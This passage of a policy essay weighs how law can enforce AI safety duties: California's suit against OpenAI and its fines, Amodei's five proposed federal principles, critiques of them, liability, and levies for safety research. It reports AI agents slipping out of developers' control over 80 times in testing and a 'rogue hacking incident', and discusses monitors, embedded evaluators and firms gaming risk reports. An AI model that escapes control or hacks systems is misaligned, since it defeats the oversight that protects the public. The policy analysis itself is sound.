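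The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as violations, two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead counted every Californian who read a misleading statement, 1 million readers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have counted violations broadly before. Johnson & Johnson owed $302 million for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, largely because the courts counted individual marketing materials.

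The court order may matter more than the money. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to put monitoring and secure test environments in place. If a court agreed, a judge would supervise safety practices at a frontier developer and could punish disobedience. Judges aren't experts in AI, so they would probably have to rely on outside monitors much like the embedded evaluators. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

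### Amodei's five principles

A lawsuit can take years, and Amodei wants Congress to act sooner. In June 2026 he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
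3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability just because it had complied with the federal law. Both positions have a downside for Anthropic, since large companies usually ask for a single national standard and protection from liability.

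Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on states' rights and liability but doubts that the first three elements would have much force. The leading developers already write risk reports and test their models. He can't see how a law could require reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily game, and asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. A compulsory test has the same problem unless the law also sets the result that stops a release. Embedded evaluators have had less access than companies promised, but a law could make full access a condition of operating.

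Whether the speed limits could be enforced would depend on how Congress wrote them. A waiting period, such as the one Amodei recommends before a new model helps to build the next one, is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check dates and computer logs. A limit on the rate of progress is much harder to enforce. If the legal limit were double the old rate, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would be too uncertain for a court to tell whether the company had broken it.

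Amodei wants liability to be based on fault, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. One objection is that a developer that takes every reasonable precaution and still causes a disaster would pay nothing, and the victims would bear the cost. If developers owe compensation because they profit from a danger they impose on others, they should pay in those cases too. Strict liability would make them do so, though it might also drive smaller developers out of business.

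### Which duties the law can enforce

Honest reporting is the duty best suited to legal enforcement of the three. Courts have centuries of practice in deciding whether someone lied, and a false statement leaves a record. Prosecutors and investors can use existing law, and SB 53 removes the need to find a misled customer. But companies may respond by saying less. Laws against deception can punish only what a company chose to say, so they work properly only alongside rules that require disclosure.

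Limits are enforceable when they are specific. A judge can tell whether a company tested a model before release or left its monitors running, but it is hard for anyone to tell whether the company "sufficiently" reduced a risk. SB 53 lets each company choose such vague wording for itself. The European Commission can use its own judgement where the wording is vague, which gives it more power over developers but makes its decisions harder to predict.

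The law does least to enforce the duty to fund safety research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to alignment research, but no statute required the spending. The FTC would have had trouble showing that the pledge affected what customers bought, because they weren't buying alignment research. Recruits who joined because of the pledge had perhaps the best complaint, but they would have had to prove that they relied on it and lost something as a result. The people who would have benefited most, those whom AI might one day harm, could not sue over research that was never done.

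A large developer could make such a pledge binding under SB 53 by writing it into its safety framework, at least until it revised the framework. Courts also sometimes order spending on prevention. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, with most of the money going to remove the hazard from homes. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly include money for safety research, but only after something had gone wrong.

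A levy would be simpler, because tax authorities are good at collecting a fixed share of a number that companies already report to investors, and they wouldn't need to judge whether a research programme is genuine. A 1% levy on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $400 million a year, roughly 40 times the whole AI Safety Fund. Someone independent of the companies would still have to decide which research to pay for.
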